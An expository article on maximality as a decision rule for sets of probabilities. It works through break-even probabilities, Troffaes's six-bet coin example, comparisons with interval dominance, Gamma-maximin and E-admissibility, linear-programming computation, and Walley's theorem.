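# Maximality with Sets of Probabilities: When Acts Become Incomparable and How Much Depends on the Bounds

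## What the rule says and when two acts become incomparable

Maximality is a rule for making choices when a person's uncertainty is represented by a set of probability functions rather than a single function. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have all worked with the rule, sometimes under other names. It counts one option as better than another only if the first has higher expected utility under every function in the set. The person may choose any available option that no other available option beats in this way. If one option has higher expected utility under some functions and lower under others, the rule leaves the pair unranked. A very small difference in the probabilities can determine whether this happens.

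### States, acts and credal sets

This section uses the vocabulary of ordinary decision theory, which *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) summarizes. A *state* is one way the world might turn out, and exactly one state is true. An *act* is an option with a definite result in each state. *Utility* is a number measuring how desirable a result is to the person choosing, so for most purposes an act is a list of utilities, one per state. Many authors call such a list a *gamble*. Given a probability for each state, an act's *expected utility* is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its state.

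Suppose a person can accept a bet that gains 60 units of utility if an event E happens and loses 40 if it does not, or decline and get 0 either way. If p is the probability of E, the bet's expected utility is 60p − 40(1 − p), or 100p − 40. A person with one definite value for p can decide from this alone, betting if p is above 0.4 and declining if it is below.

Evidence often fails to single out one value, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of someone who assigns probability 0.75 to global mean surface temperature rising by more than four degrees by 2080, and who would struggle to explain why the answer is not 0.75001. Such a person might instead keep every probability function that the evidence leaves open, and the set of those functions is their *credal set*. For a single event, the set often gives an interval of probabilities.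 "P(E) in [0.41, 0.70]" stands for all the functions that give E a probability from 0.41 to 0.70.

### Unanimous preference and maximality

An act f is *unanimously preferred* to an act g when f has strictly higher expected utility than g under every probability function in the credal set. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) treat this comparison as the common core of several rival decision rules, all of which reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set has only one member. Under this strict definition, a tie under a single function rules out the preference, although weaker definitions allow some ties.

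*Maximality* is the rule that a person may choose an act if no available act is unanimously preferred to it. If P(E) is in [0.41, 0.70], the expected gain from the bet ranges from 1 to 30. The gain is always positive, so betting is unanimously preferred to declining, and declining is not maximal. If P(E) is in [0.39, 0.70], the expected gain ranges from −1 to 30, so neither act is unanimously preferred to the other and both are maximal.

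Unanimous preference is transitive. If f beats g under every function and g beats h under every function, then f beats h under every function, because under each function the comparison just orders three numbers. The relation is also incomplete, as the interval [0.39, 0.70] has shown. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, uses a version that allows some ties and describes it as the intersection of many expected-utility rankings, one for each function, so it keeps only the comparisons they all share. On a finite menu, at least one act is always permissible. A search can begin at any act and move to another whenever that one is preferred. Transitivity prevents it from returning to an act it has left, so it must eventually stop at a maximal act.

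A maximal act need not be the best act. The best act must be at least as good as every other available act, so if two acts are incomparable, neither is best. Bradley proves that if the relation is transitive and a best act exists, the best acts and the maximal acts are the same, but often no best act exists. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that we need a rule for such cases because people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Calling an act maximal is therefore a fairly weak recommendation. Bradley compares this to a vegetarian striking every dish with meat off a menu. The remaining dishes have all passed a test, but they need not be equally good.

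Two acts are *incomparable* when neither is unanimously preferred and their expected utilities differ under at least one probability function in the credal set. If their expected utilities are equal under every function in the set, the person is *indifferent* between them. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that someone who is indifferent has concluded that the two options are equally good, while someone who is undecided has reached no such conclusion.

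The difference also shows up in behaviour. Suppose a coin is known to be fair and a bet on it gains 50 on heads and loses 50 on tails. Its expected utility is 0 under every function, so a person is indifferent between taking it and declining, and an extra half unit in both states is enough to make the bet preferred. Now go back to the bet on E with bounds of 0.39 and 0.70. Add half a unit in both states and the expected gain runs from −0.5 to 30.5, which still straddles zero. The improved bet is unanimously preferred to the original one, and yet both are incomparable with declining. (The expected gains of the two bets cover almost the same range. That does not matter, because the comparison goes function by function, and under each function the improved bet is ahead by exactly half a unit.)

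### Where the rule came from

The idea of a maximal option came to this literature from social choice theory, which studies how a group can rank options when its members disagree. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, traces the term to Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). The probability functions in a credal set correspond to the members of the group, so an act is unanimously preferred when it is preferred under every function in the set.

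Schervish and colleagues list Levi's *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) among the early studies of maximality. Levi allowed more than one probability function because of limits in the evidence, not because people are unsure of their own beliefs. In a later passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi held that on some evidence a definite number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary". Levi came to defend a more demanding rule, E-admissibility, under which an act must be the best of all the available acts under at least one function. In 1980 Levi still accepted maximality in certain special cases, but later rejected it there too.

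In economics, Bewley (1986) derived the same relation from preference axioms in *Knightian Decision Theory*. He dropped the axiom that a person can rank every pair of acts and added an assumption of inertia, that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it. Schervish and colleagues attribute the name maximality to Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Walley's version also excludes an act if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

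### Which functions need checking

A credal set usually has infinitely many members, but checking a few of them is enough. For two acts f and g, let f − g be the amount by which f's utility exceeds g's in each state. Then f is unanimously preferred to g exactly when f − g has a positive expectation under every probability function in the set. If p is a mixture of two functions q and r, with weight w on q and 1 − w on r, then the expectation of f − g under p is w times its expectation under q plus (1 − w) times its expectation under r. A weighted average of two positive numbers is positive, so a preference that holds under both q and r holds under every mixture of them.

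A convex set is one that contains all mixtures of its members, and its *extreme points* are the members that are not mixtures of two others. If there are finitely many states and the set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, every member is a mixture of extreme points, so it is enough to check those. The extreme points of an interval are its two endpoints, which is why the figures for the bet came only from 0.41 (or 0.39) and 0.70. The *lower expectation* of an act, or of a difference between acts, is its smallest expected utility over the credal set, and the *upper expectation* is the largest. Both also occur at extreme points.

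The urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 illustrates the check with three states. It holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The extreme points are "all 60 are blue" and "all 60 are yellow". The difference in expected utility between a bet that pays 1 on red and a bet that pays 1 on blue is the probability of red minus the probability of blue. This is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 at the first extreme point and 1/3 − 0 = 1/3 at the second, so the bets are incomparable. For a bet on "not blue" and a bet on "not red", the difference is (1 − P(blue)) − (1 − P(red)), which is also P(red) − P(blue), so these bets are incomparable as well.

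Many experimental subjects choose red over blue in the first pair and "not red" over "not blue" in the second. No single probability function can justify both choices as strict preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Maximality allows both choices, but it also allows the opposite ones, so it doesn't explain why this pattern is common.

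The urn also shows why the rule needs the full set of probability functions and not just a pair of bounds for each event. Blue has a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and so does yellow, but the probability that a marble is either blue or yellow is exactly 2/3. A bet on "blue or yellow" therefore has a definite expected utility, which can't be worked out from the separate bounds on blue and yellow alone.

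The averaging argument also applies to credal sets with gaps, such as one built from two experts, one of whom put the probability of E at 0.41 and the other at 0.70. Adding all the mixtures of these two probability functions, called taking the convex hull, cannot remove a preference, because any preference that holds under both functions also holds under their mixtures, and it cannot create one, because the original functions are still in the set. Theorists dispute whether credal sets ought to be convex, as Schervish and colleagues acknowledge, but as long as utilities are definite, the answer does not affect any comparison between two acts.

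Other changes to the set can matter a good deal. Removing functions preserves every existing preference, because whatever held under all the old functions holds under those that remain, and it may also create new preferences. Adding functions may make two acts incomparable where one was preferred before, but it can't reverse a preference. A reversal requires the person to replace the old functions with others, for example by moving from [0.41, 0.70] to [0.20, 0.39], where the bet's expected gain runs from −20 to −1.

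Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, counts it in favour of maximality that shrinking the credal set never readmits an excluded act. Gamma-maximin, which chooses the act with the highest lower expectation, lacks this property. With bounds of 0.39 and 0.70, it selects declining, whose expectation is 0, over the bet, whose lower expectation is −1. If the lower bound rises to 0.41, it selects the bet, which it had excluded before.

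### The break-even probability

When two acts depend on a single event, one number tells the whole story. Let f − g equal a if the event happens and b if it does not. If the event has probability p, the expected difference is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b),

which is zero when p = b/(b − a). This is the *break-even probability*. It lies strictly between 0 and 1 when a and b have opposite signs. If both are positive, f is better whatever happens, and no opinion about the event could make the acts incomparable. For the bet on E, a is 60 and b is −40, so break-even is −40/−100, or 0.4.

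Two such acts are comparable when the break-even probability lies outside the interval and incomparable when it lies inside.

| Bounds on P(E) | Expected gain from the bet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 to 0.70 | 1 to 30 | Bet preferred |
| 0.41 to 1.00 | 1 to 60 | Bet preferred |
| 0.39 to 0.70 | −1 to 30 | Incomparable |
| 0.39 to 0.41 | −1 to 1 | Incomparable |
| 0.20 to 0.39 | −20 to −1 | Declining preferred |

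Whether the two acts are comparable depends on where the interval for the probability of E lies relative to 0.4, and the interval's width is a poor guide to this. If the lower bound is above 0.4, the bet is preferred whatever the upper bound, so a person with bounds of 0.41 and 1.00 prefers the bet. A person with bounds of 0.39 and 0.41 has no definite preference, even though the interval is only two percentage points wide.

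Suppose the lower bound falls gradually from 0.41 to 0.39 while the upper bound stays at 0.70. The lower expectation of the bet is 100 times the lower bound, minus 40, so it falls continuously from 1 to −1. The bet is permissible throughout, but declining it switches from ruled out to allowed when the lower bound reaches 0.40.

Ordinary expected utility also has a threshold at 0.4, but mistakes near it matter little because the two acts are nearly equal there. Someone with a single probability of 0.39 who bets gives up only 1 unit in expectation, as does someone at 0.41 who declines. Under maximality, a person with bounds of 0.39 and 0.70 may decline even though declining gives up 30 units in expectation under the highest probability in the set. Whether that is a fault seems to depend on why the lower bound is 0.39. If the evidence leaves that probability open, the person has some reason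 to hesitate. If somebody rounded the interval outwards to reach it, a rounding convention is all that permits the person to give up as much as 30 units.

Troffaes objects to picking one probability function arbitrarily when the evidence leaves several open, because the optimal act may change with the pick. The objection is fair, but the acts that maximality permits can likewise change with the choice of bounds.

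### How near a pair is to comparability

Some incomparable pairs of acts are very close to a preference and others are far from one, so it helps to measure how far. Karni and Vierø (2021) develop measures of how incomplete a person's preferences are overall. For a single pair of acts, two simpler quantities are enough.

One way to measure how close two acts are to being comparable is by how far a bound would have to move for one act to be preferred. With P(E) in [0.39, 0.70], the lower bound must rise by more than 0.01 for the bet to be preferred, or the upper bound must fall by more than 0.30 for declining to be preferred.

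The other quantity is the *sweetening* needed, a fixed amount of utility added to one act in every state. Adding s to f makes f unanimously preferred to g when s is larger than g's expected advantage over f under every function. Over a closed credal set, this means s must exceed the upper expectation of g − f. When f is the bet and g is declining, the expectation of g − f is largest at 0.39, where it is 1, so the bet needs a sweetening of more than 1. Declining needs a sweetening of more than 30.

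The same formula covers pairs that are already comparable. With P(E) in [0.41, 0.70], the upper expectation of g − f is −1, so the bet would still be preferred if its payoff in every state fell by any amount less than 1 unit. Troffaes interprets unanimous preference this way, as a willingness to pay some positive price to have one act instead of the other.

For acts that depend on one event, the sweetening is the distance in probability multiplied by a − b: 100 × 0.01 = 1 and 100 × 0.30 = 30. Scaling up the stakes therefore increases the sweetening but leaves the distance in probability unchanged. With a gain of 6,000 against a loss of 4,000, break-even is still 0.4 and the lower bound is still 0.01 short of it, but the sweetening needed is now more than 100. The distance in probability matters to someone who doubts the bounds, and the sweetening matters to someone who wants to know how much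 extra payoff would settle the choice.

With more than two states, the bounds can shift in several directions at once, so there is no single measure of how far they shift, but the sweetening is still one number for each act. In Ellsberg's urn, the bet on red and the bet on blue each need more than a third of the prize added before being preferred to the other.

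## Six bets on one coin

When two acts depend on one event, a single break-even probability determines whether they are comparable. A longer menu of acts has many such thresholds, and Troffaes gives an example small enough to list them all. A person may take one of six bets on a coin toss, knowing only that the probability of heads, p, is at least 0.28 and at most 0.70.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Range over [0.28, 0.70] |
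|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Bets 1, 3 and 6 improve as heads becomes more probable, bets 2 and 4 get worse, and bet 5 pays the same either way. No bet pays at least as much as another on both heads and tails, so the payoffs alone don't rule out any bet. Someone with a single value of p would take bet 2 if p were below 0.40, bet 3 if p were between 0.40 and 2/3, and bet 1 if p were higher. The interval includes values of p from all three ranges.

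### Fifteen break-even probabilities

Six bets make fifteen pairs, each with its own break-even probability. For example, bets 4 and 5 break even when 3 − 2.5p = 2.35, so p = 0.26. The table lists all fifteen probabilities in order and shows which bet is ahead below and above each one.

| Break-even p | Ahead below it | Ahead above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | Bet 4 | Bet 5 |
| 0.286 | Bet 4 | Bet 3 |
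| 0.350 | Bet 5 | Bet 3 |
| 0.400 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 |
| 0.4125 | Bet 2 | Bet 5 |
| 0.462 | Bet 4 | Bet 1 |
| 0.478 | Bet 4 | Bet 6 |
| 0.500 | Bet 2 | Bet 1 |
| 0.512 | Bet 2 | Bet 6 |
| 0.5875 | Bet 5 | Bet 1 |
| 0.602 | Bet 5 | Bet 6 |
| 0.667 | Bet 3 | Bet 1 |
| 0.667 | Bet 2 | Bet 4 |
| 0.676 | Bet 3 | Bet 6 |
| 0.750 | Bet 1 | Bet 6 |

Only the thresholds in the top and bottom rows lie outside [0.28, 0.70]. Since p is always above 0.26, bet 5 is unanimously preferred to bet 4, and since p is always below 0.75, bet 1 is unanimously preferred to bet 6. The other thirteen pairs are incomparable. Bets 4 and 6 drop out, leaving bets 1, 2, 3 and 5 as the maximal acts.

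Both exclusions are narrow. Bet 5's lead over bet 4 is 2.5p − 0.65, which is smallest at p = 0.28, where it is 0.05. Bet 1's lead over bet 6 is 0.3 − 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 0.70, where it is 0.02. Bringing back bet 6 would therefore take less sweetening than bringing back bet 4, but a larger change in the bounds. The upper bound would have to rise by 0.05 to reach the threshold for bet 6, while the lower bound would have to fall by only 0.02 to reach the threshold for bet 4. This is because bets 1 and 6 pay nearly the same amounts, so the difference between them changes little with p.

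### Moving one bound at a time

If the upper bound stays at 0.70 and the lower bound falls to 0.26, where bets 4 and 5 tie, bet 4 becomes maximal again. If the lower bound stays at 0.28 and the upper bound rises to 0.75, bet 6 becomes maximal again.

A cautious person who rounded the lower bound outwards from 0.28 to 0.25 would therefore count bet 4 as permissible again, because it beats bet 5 by 0.025 at p = 0.25, although it trails by 1.10 at p = 0.70. As with the earlier bet on E, it would be permissible only because of a rounding convention. Bet 4 would be an odd choice even if the evidence did leave 0.25 open, since bet 2 does better at every p below 2/3 and bet 1 does better at every p above 0.462. At every p in the interval, at least one of these two bets beats bet 4, but neither beats it throughout, and unanimous preference requires a single rival that does.

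Raising the lower bound eventually shrinks the list of maximal acts. A lower bound of 0.29 is above the threshold of 0.286, so bet 3 is now preferred to bet 4. This adds a third preference but doesn't change the maximal acts, because bet 5 had already excluded bet 4. The next threshold is 0.35. With a lower bound of 0.36, bet 3 is worth at least 2.36, more than bet 5's sure 2.35, so bet 5 is no longer maximal. At 0.41, bet 3 also excludes bet 2.

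The upper bound needs to move less than the lower bound to have an effect. Lowering it from 0.70 to 0.66 creates three preferences: bet 3 over bet 6 once the bound falls below 0.676, and both bet 3 over bet 1 and bet 2 over bet 4 once it falls below 2/3. Only the preference for bet 3 over bet 1 changes the list, because bets 4 and 6 were already off it.

With both changes together, the interval is [0.41, 0.66]. Bet 3 now beats every other bet, so it is the only maximal act, even though seven of the fifteen pairs are still incomparable. Width is again a poor guide to how many acts are maximal, since this interval is 0.25 wide, while the much narrower one from 0.39 to 0.41 leaves both bet 2 and bet 3 maximal. Knowing that p lies between 0.40 and 2/3 is enough for a definite recommendation from this menu.

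Bet 5 is the only maximal act that isn't best at any value of p. At p = 0.40, where the highest expected value among the bets is lowest, bets 2 and 3 are both worth 2.40, and bet 5 is still worth 0.05 less. Troffaes doubts that bet 5 should count as optimal, since a suitable random mixture of bets 2 and 3 has a higher expected value throughout the interval.

### Interval dominance and Gamma-maximin

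*Interval dominance* excludes an act only if its upper expectation is below another act's lower expectation. Bet 5 has the highest lower expectation on the menu, 2.35, so an act stays if its upper expectation is at least 2.35. Bet 4's upper expectation is 2.30, so it is excluded. Bet 6's is 2.78, so it stays, even though bet 1 has a higher expectation at every value of p in the interval.

This happens because the rule compares bet 1 at its worst (1.12, when p is 0.28) with bet 6 at its best (when p is 0.70), and the coin cannot have both probabilities at once. Bets 1 and 6 rise and fall together, but looking at their ranges separately ignores this. Denœux likewise criticizes interval dominance in general for keeping too many acts, because it allows a different probability function for each one. In Denœux's example, an investor chooses among four stocks whose returns depend on which of three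 economic scenarios occurs. Interval dominance excludes none of the stocks, while maximality excludes two (one of them by a margin of only 0.4, where the payoffs go as high as 96).

The rules agree about bets 4 and 5, and would still agree if the bounds moved. Bet 5 has the same value at every probability, so comparing it with bet 4's highest value is the same as comparing the two bets at p = 0.28. The rules also agree about bets 2 and 3, because bet 2 is at its best where bet 3 is at its worst. With a single event, the rules can disagree only when both acts improve, or both worsen, as the event becomes more probable.

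The two rules differ widely on bets 1 and 6. Maximality excludes bet 6 whenever the upper bound is below 0.75. With the upper bound at 0.70, interval dominance excludes bet 6 only if the lower bound is above 0.695, which makes the interval less than half a percentage point wide.

Gamma-maximin selects bet 5, which has the highest lower expectation. Bet 3 is second, with 2.28. Bet 3's lower expectation is 2 plus the lower bound, so it overtakes bet 5 when that bound passes 0.35.

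| Bounds on p | Maximality | Interval dominance | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 to 0.70 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 0.26 to 0.70 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | All six | 5 |
| 0.28 to 0.75 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 0.36 to 0.70 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 |
| 0.41 to 0.70 | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 6 | 3 |
| 0.28 to 0.66 | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 0.41 to 0.66 | 3 | 1, 3, 6 | 3 |

When the lower bound passes 0.35, bet 5 leaves the list of bets allowed under maximality, which already included bet 3, while the Gamma-maximin recommendation switches from bet 5 to bet 3. The upper bound doesn't affect the Gamma-maximin choice here. With the lower bound at 0.28, the choice is bet 5 for any upper bound from 0.42 to 1. Whether this is a merit depends on whether a rule should take into account how good bets 1 and 3 might be. Troffaes accepts Gamma-maximin for people who care only about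 the most pessimistic assessment.

### Computing the maximal acts

A table of break-even probabilities is enough to compare six bets on one coin. When there are more than two states, there is no single p to solve for, so the usual method is *linear programming*, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the quantities in it must satisfy linear constraints. To test whether f is unanimously preferred to g, we use it to compute the lower expectation of f − g and check whether the result is positive.

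For bets 5 and 4, the difference is 1.85 on heads and −0.65 on tails. The program minimizes 1.85 × P(heads) − 0.65 × P(tails), subject to the two probabilities adding up to 1 and P(heads) lying between 0.28 and 0.70. The minimum is 0.05, at P(heads) = 0.28.

The linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual constructs the difference between the bets from stakes the person already finds acceptable. A lower bound of 0.28 on heads means that the person will pay any price below 0.28 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. Buying 2.5 such tickets at 0.28 each and adding a sure 0.05 yields 2.5 × 0.72 + 0.05 = 1.85 on heads and −2.5 × 0.28 + 0.05 = −0.65 on tails, which is the difference between bets 5 and 4. The sure 0.05 is again the lower expectation of that difference.

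The number of tickets measures how strongly the verdict depends on that bound. Each fall of 0.01 in the lower bound reduces bet 5's lead by 0.025, so a fall of 0.02 eliminates the whole 0.05. For bets 1 and 6, the relevant tickets are on the upper bound, and there are only 0.4 of them. Linear programming software normally reports these numbers along with the answer, so anyone who computes maximal acts this way can see which bounds each exclusion depends on, even in problems with too many states for a break-even table.

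Maximality takes more computation than interval dominance because it requires solving more programs. It compares each act with every other in both directions, so a menu of n acts requires n² − n lower expectations. Interval dominance needs one lower and one upper expectation per act, or 2n in all. That makes 30 against 12 for the six bets, and 65,280 against 512 for 256 acts. Troffaes concludes that interval dominance is faster but leaves a longer list of acts. Since every maximal act also survives interval dominance, he suggests applying interval dominance first and testing only the survivors for maximality.

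Later work has reduced the computation needed for maximality, which makes the screen less attractive. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, first rank the acts by expected utility under any one function in the credal set. An act can't be unanimously preferred to one that ranks above it, so each act needs testing only against those higher up. This halves the maximum number of programs, to n(n − 1)/2. Leaving aside ties, the top act is maximal without any tests, and testing of any other act can stop once an act is found that is unanimously preferred to it.

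At p = 0.49, the midpoint of the interval, the bets rank 3, 5, 2, 1, 6, 4 from highest to lowest. Bet 4 needs two tests, because bet 3 does not exclude it but bet 5 does. Bet 6 needs four, because only bet 1, the fourth in the ranking, excludes it. Bets 1, 2 and 5 need three, two and one respectively. The total is 12 tests, as many as Troffaes counts for interval dominance, but maximality leaves fewer bets than interval dominance does.

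Individual programs can also stop early, because only the sign of the lower expectation matters, not its exact value. In a test of whether g is unanimously preferred to f, the solver can stop with a no once it finds a function in the credal set under which f does better, or with a yes once the dual finds a package with a positive sure amount.

Nakharutai and colleagues timed their ranking method on randomly generated menus of 16, 64 and 256 acts, with 4 or 64 states, and varied how many of the acts were maximal. Their method was the fastest in every setting. They were surprised to find that screening by interval dominance first made it slower. This happened because screening takes the same number of programs whatever the menu looks like, while the ranking method often rules out a bad act in one or two. Screening did help a rival method by Jansen, Augustin and Schollmeyer (2017), which solves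 one very large program per act and was about ten times slower without screening.

The simpler rules now take less computation too. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021) gives algorithms that, for n acts, solve n linear programs for Gamma-maximin and 2n − 1 for interval dominance. The interval dominance count is one fewer than Troffaes's because the Gamma-maximin act always survives. The early-stopping versions save time when the person has stated few bounds relative to the number of acts and states, but lose this advantage when the bounds far outnumber the acts and states.

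### Shorter lists and better questions

Faster computation does not shorten the list of maximal acts. Four bets out of six give the person little guidance, and on a large menu there may be hundreds of maximal acts. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) lets the person set a limit, k, on how many acts the rule may return. The rule chooses the set of k acts that minimizes regret, where the regret of holding act f when g was available is the upper expectation of g − f.

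They give two versions, which differ in who moves first. In the minimax version, the person commits to one act in the set, and an imaginary opponent then picks the omitted act that makes that commitment look worst. In the maximin version, the opponent picks an omitted act first, and the person responds with the best reply in the set.

With a limit of one, both versions choose bet 5 from the six bets as the best single compromise. Its maximum regret is 0.53 (against bet 2, at p = 0.28). With a limit of two, both drop bet 5 and choose bets 2 and 3, which lowers the maximum regret to 0.10.

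With a limit of four, the maximin version returns exactly the four maximal bets. The minimax version returns bets 1, 2, 3 and 6, so it includes bet 6, which maximality excludes, and omits bet 5, which maximality allows. In the minimax version, the person commits to bet 3, which could fall short of bet 6 by 0.08 but of bet 5 by only 0.07, so omitting bet 5 risks the smaller shortfall. Bet 1 beats bet 6, but the person can't switch to it after committing to bet 3. In the maximin version, the person can answer bet 4 with bet 5 and bet 6 with bet 1.

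Nakharutai and colleagues prove that both versions always return at least one maximal act, and they report that the maximin version usually returns only maximal acts. The minimax version runs in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the menu's size. The maximin version is harder to compute because it contains an NP-complete step, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems. The work is still manageable when k is small.

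Narrowing the bounds can also shorten the list, and it matters which bound one asks about. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Destercke (2024), in *Elicitation for decision problems under severe uncertainties*, describe a procedure for choosing the next question to put to an expert. For each possible question, the procedure finds the most informative answer the expert could consistently give and counts the maximal acts that would remain after that answer. It then selects the question that could leave the fewest.

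The example has six investment funds whose profits depend on whether inflation is low, moderate or high. The expert says only that low inflation is at least as probable as either alternative, which leaves four maximal funds. Asking next for the lower probability of low inflation would not help, because it must be between 1/3 and 1/2, and no answer in that range would exclude a fund. A question about high inflation could exclude two. The expert puts its lower probability at 0.2, which excludes one. A question about moderate inflation could then exclude more, but the expert again answers 0.2, which excludes none. The procedure stops with three funds left, because no possible answer to the remaining question, about low inflation, would exclude another.

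The table of break-even probabilities can be used in the same way for the coin. If further evidence could tighten either bound by about 0.05, investigating the upper bound would be more useful, because lowering it to 0.65 would eliminate bet 1, while raising the lower bound to 0.33 would leave all four bets maximal.

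## Two opposite bets and a sure payment

Bet 5 in the coin example was maximal even though, for each probability of heads, some other bet was worth more. Schervish and colleagues give a similar but smaller example. Bet f pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, bet g pays 1 if the event does not happen and nothing otherwise, and act h pays 0.4 for certain. The probability of the event, p, lies in [0.25, 0.75].

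The expected utilities are p for f, 1 − p for g and 0.4 for h. Acts f and g have equal expected utility at p = 0.5, f and h at 0.4, and g and h at 0.6. All three values lie inside the interval, so every pair is incomparable and all three acts are maximal. Yet h is not the best act at any probability, because the better of f and g always has an expected utility of at least 0.5.

### One function or several

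Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits an act only if it is the best available under at least one function in the credal set. Maximality lets a person use a different function to defend the act against each rival. It therefore permits h, which does at least as well as f when p is 0.4 or less and at least as well as g when p is 0.6 or more. E-admissibility permits f and g but not h, because no single value of p makes h at least as good as both bets.

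With only two acts, E-admissibility and maximality agree, because each act has a single rival. On longer menus every E-admissible act is still maximal, because an act that is best under one probability function cannot be worse than a rival under all of them. Gamma-maximin differs from both rules here and selects only h, because the lower expectations of f and g are both only 0.25.

### How far the bounds must move

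Act h stops being maximal if the lower bound rises above 0.4, because f is then preferred to h, or if the upper bound falls below 0.6, because g is then preferred to h.

| Bounds on p | Maximality | E-admissibility | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | f, g, h | f, g | h |
| 0.39 to 0.61 | f, g, h | f, g | h |
| 0.41 to 0.75 | f, g | f, g | f |
| 0.25 to 0.59 | f, g | f, g | g |
| 0.51 to 0.75 | f | f | f |

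E-admissibility gives the same answer in the first four rows. For this menu, its answer changes only when a bound crosses 0.5, where the ranking of f and g reverses.

The result also depends on the size of the sure payment. With the original bounds, a payment below 0.25 is not maximal, because both bets have a higher expected value under every probability in the set. A payment from 0.25 up to just under 0.5 is maximal but not E-admissible. From 0.5 to 0.75 it is both, and above 0.75 it is the only act that is maximal or E-admissible.

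As long as the interval contains 0.5, the smallest maximal payment (here 0.25) is the lower bound or 1 minus the upper bound, whichever is larger, while the smallest E-admissible payment stays at 0.5. With bounds of 0.45 and 0.60, the two rules disagree only about payments from 0.45 up to, but not including, 0.5. With bounds of 0 and 1, even a sure payment of 0.01 is maximal against two bets with a prize of 1.

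*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. The person may defend an act with different probability functions against different rivals, provided the functions differ by no more than a tolerance the person sets. Defending h requires a p of at most 0.4 against f and at least 0.6 against g, a gap of 0.2. For a sure payment of 0.49 the gap is only 0.02. A tolerance of 0.1 would permit sure payments of 0.45 or more. If the tolerance is zero the rule is E-admissibility, and if it is large enough the rule is maximality.

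### Tossing a coin between the bets

A *mixed act* leaves the choice to a random device with known chances. Suppose the person tosses a fair coin that has no connection with the event, and takes f on heads and g on tails. Whether or not the event happens, the person has a half chance of holding the bet that pays. The toss is therefore worth 0.5 under every probability function, which is 0.1 more than h. Howard Raiffa made the same point in 1961 about a ball drawn from an urn of unknown composition. A person who guesses the ball's colour by tossing a fair coin has a half chance of being right, whatever the urn contains.

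With the original bounds, the coin need not be fair. Any device that selects f with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7 gives a mixed act that is unanimously preferred to h. A fair coin works with any bounds, including 0 and 1, so h is never maximal when the fair toss is on the menu.

Troffaes uses a mixed act to exclude bet 5, which pays 2.35 on both heads and tails. Taking bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80% is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on heads and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 on tails. This mixture is worth more than bet 5 on either result, so it excludes bet 5 whatever the bounds on the probability of heads. Over the original interval from 0.28 to 0.70, any probability of taking bet 2 between about 12% and 23% would also exclude bet 5.

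No mixed act can exclude an E-admissible act in this way. Under the probability function that makes the E-admissible act best, each act in the mixture is worth no more than it, so their average is worth no more either. Troffaes counts this as an advantage of E-admissibility.

### Walley's theorem

Walley proved that the two rules permit exactly the same acts when the credal set is closed and convex and the set of options is convex, meaning that every mixture of available acts is available. Under these conditions, if an act is not best under any function in the credal set, some other available act has higher expected utility under every function in the set.

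The minimax theorem from game theory shows why. Suppose h isn't best under any function in the credal set. Then under each function, some available act is worth more than h. Take the largest such advantage under each function, and let d be the smallest of these over the credal set. Because the set is closed, d is positive. Consider a game in which the person chooses a mixture and an opponent chooses the function. The minimax theorem guarantees that some mixture is worth at least d more than h whichever function the opponent chooses. In the three-act example, the largest advantage is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.1, and the fair coin toss is worth 0.1 more than h at every p. In Troffaes's example, the largest advantage is smallest at p = 0.40, where it is 0.05, and the 20–80 mixture is also worth 0.05 more than bet 5.

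Schervish and colleagues extend the theorem to open credal sets when the options are mixtures of finitely many acts, but the theorem can fail for credal sets that contain only part of their boundary.

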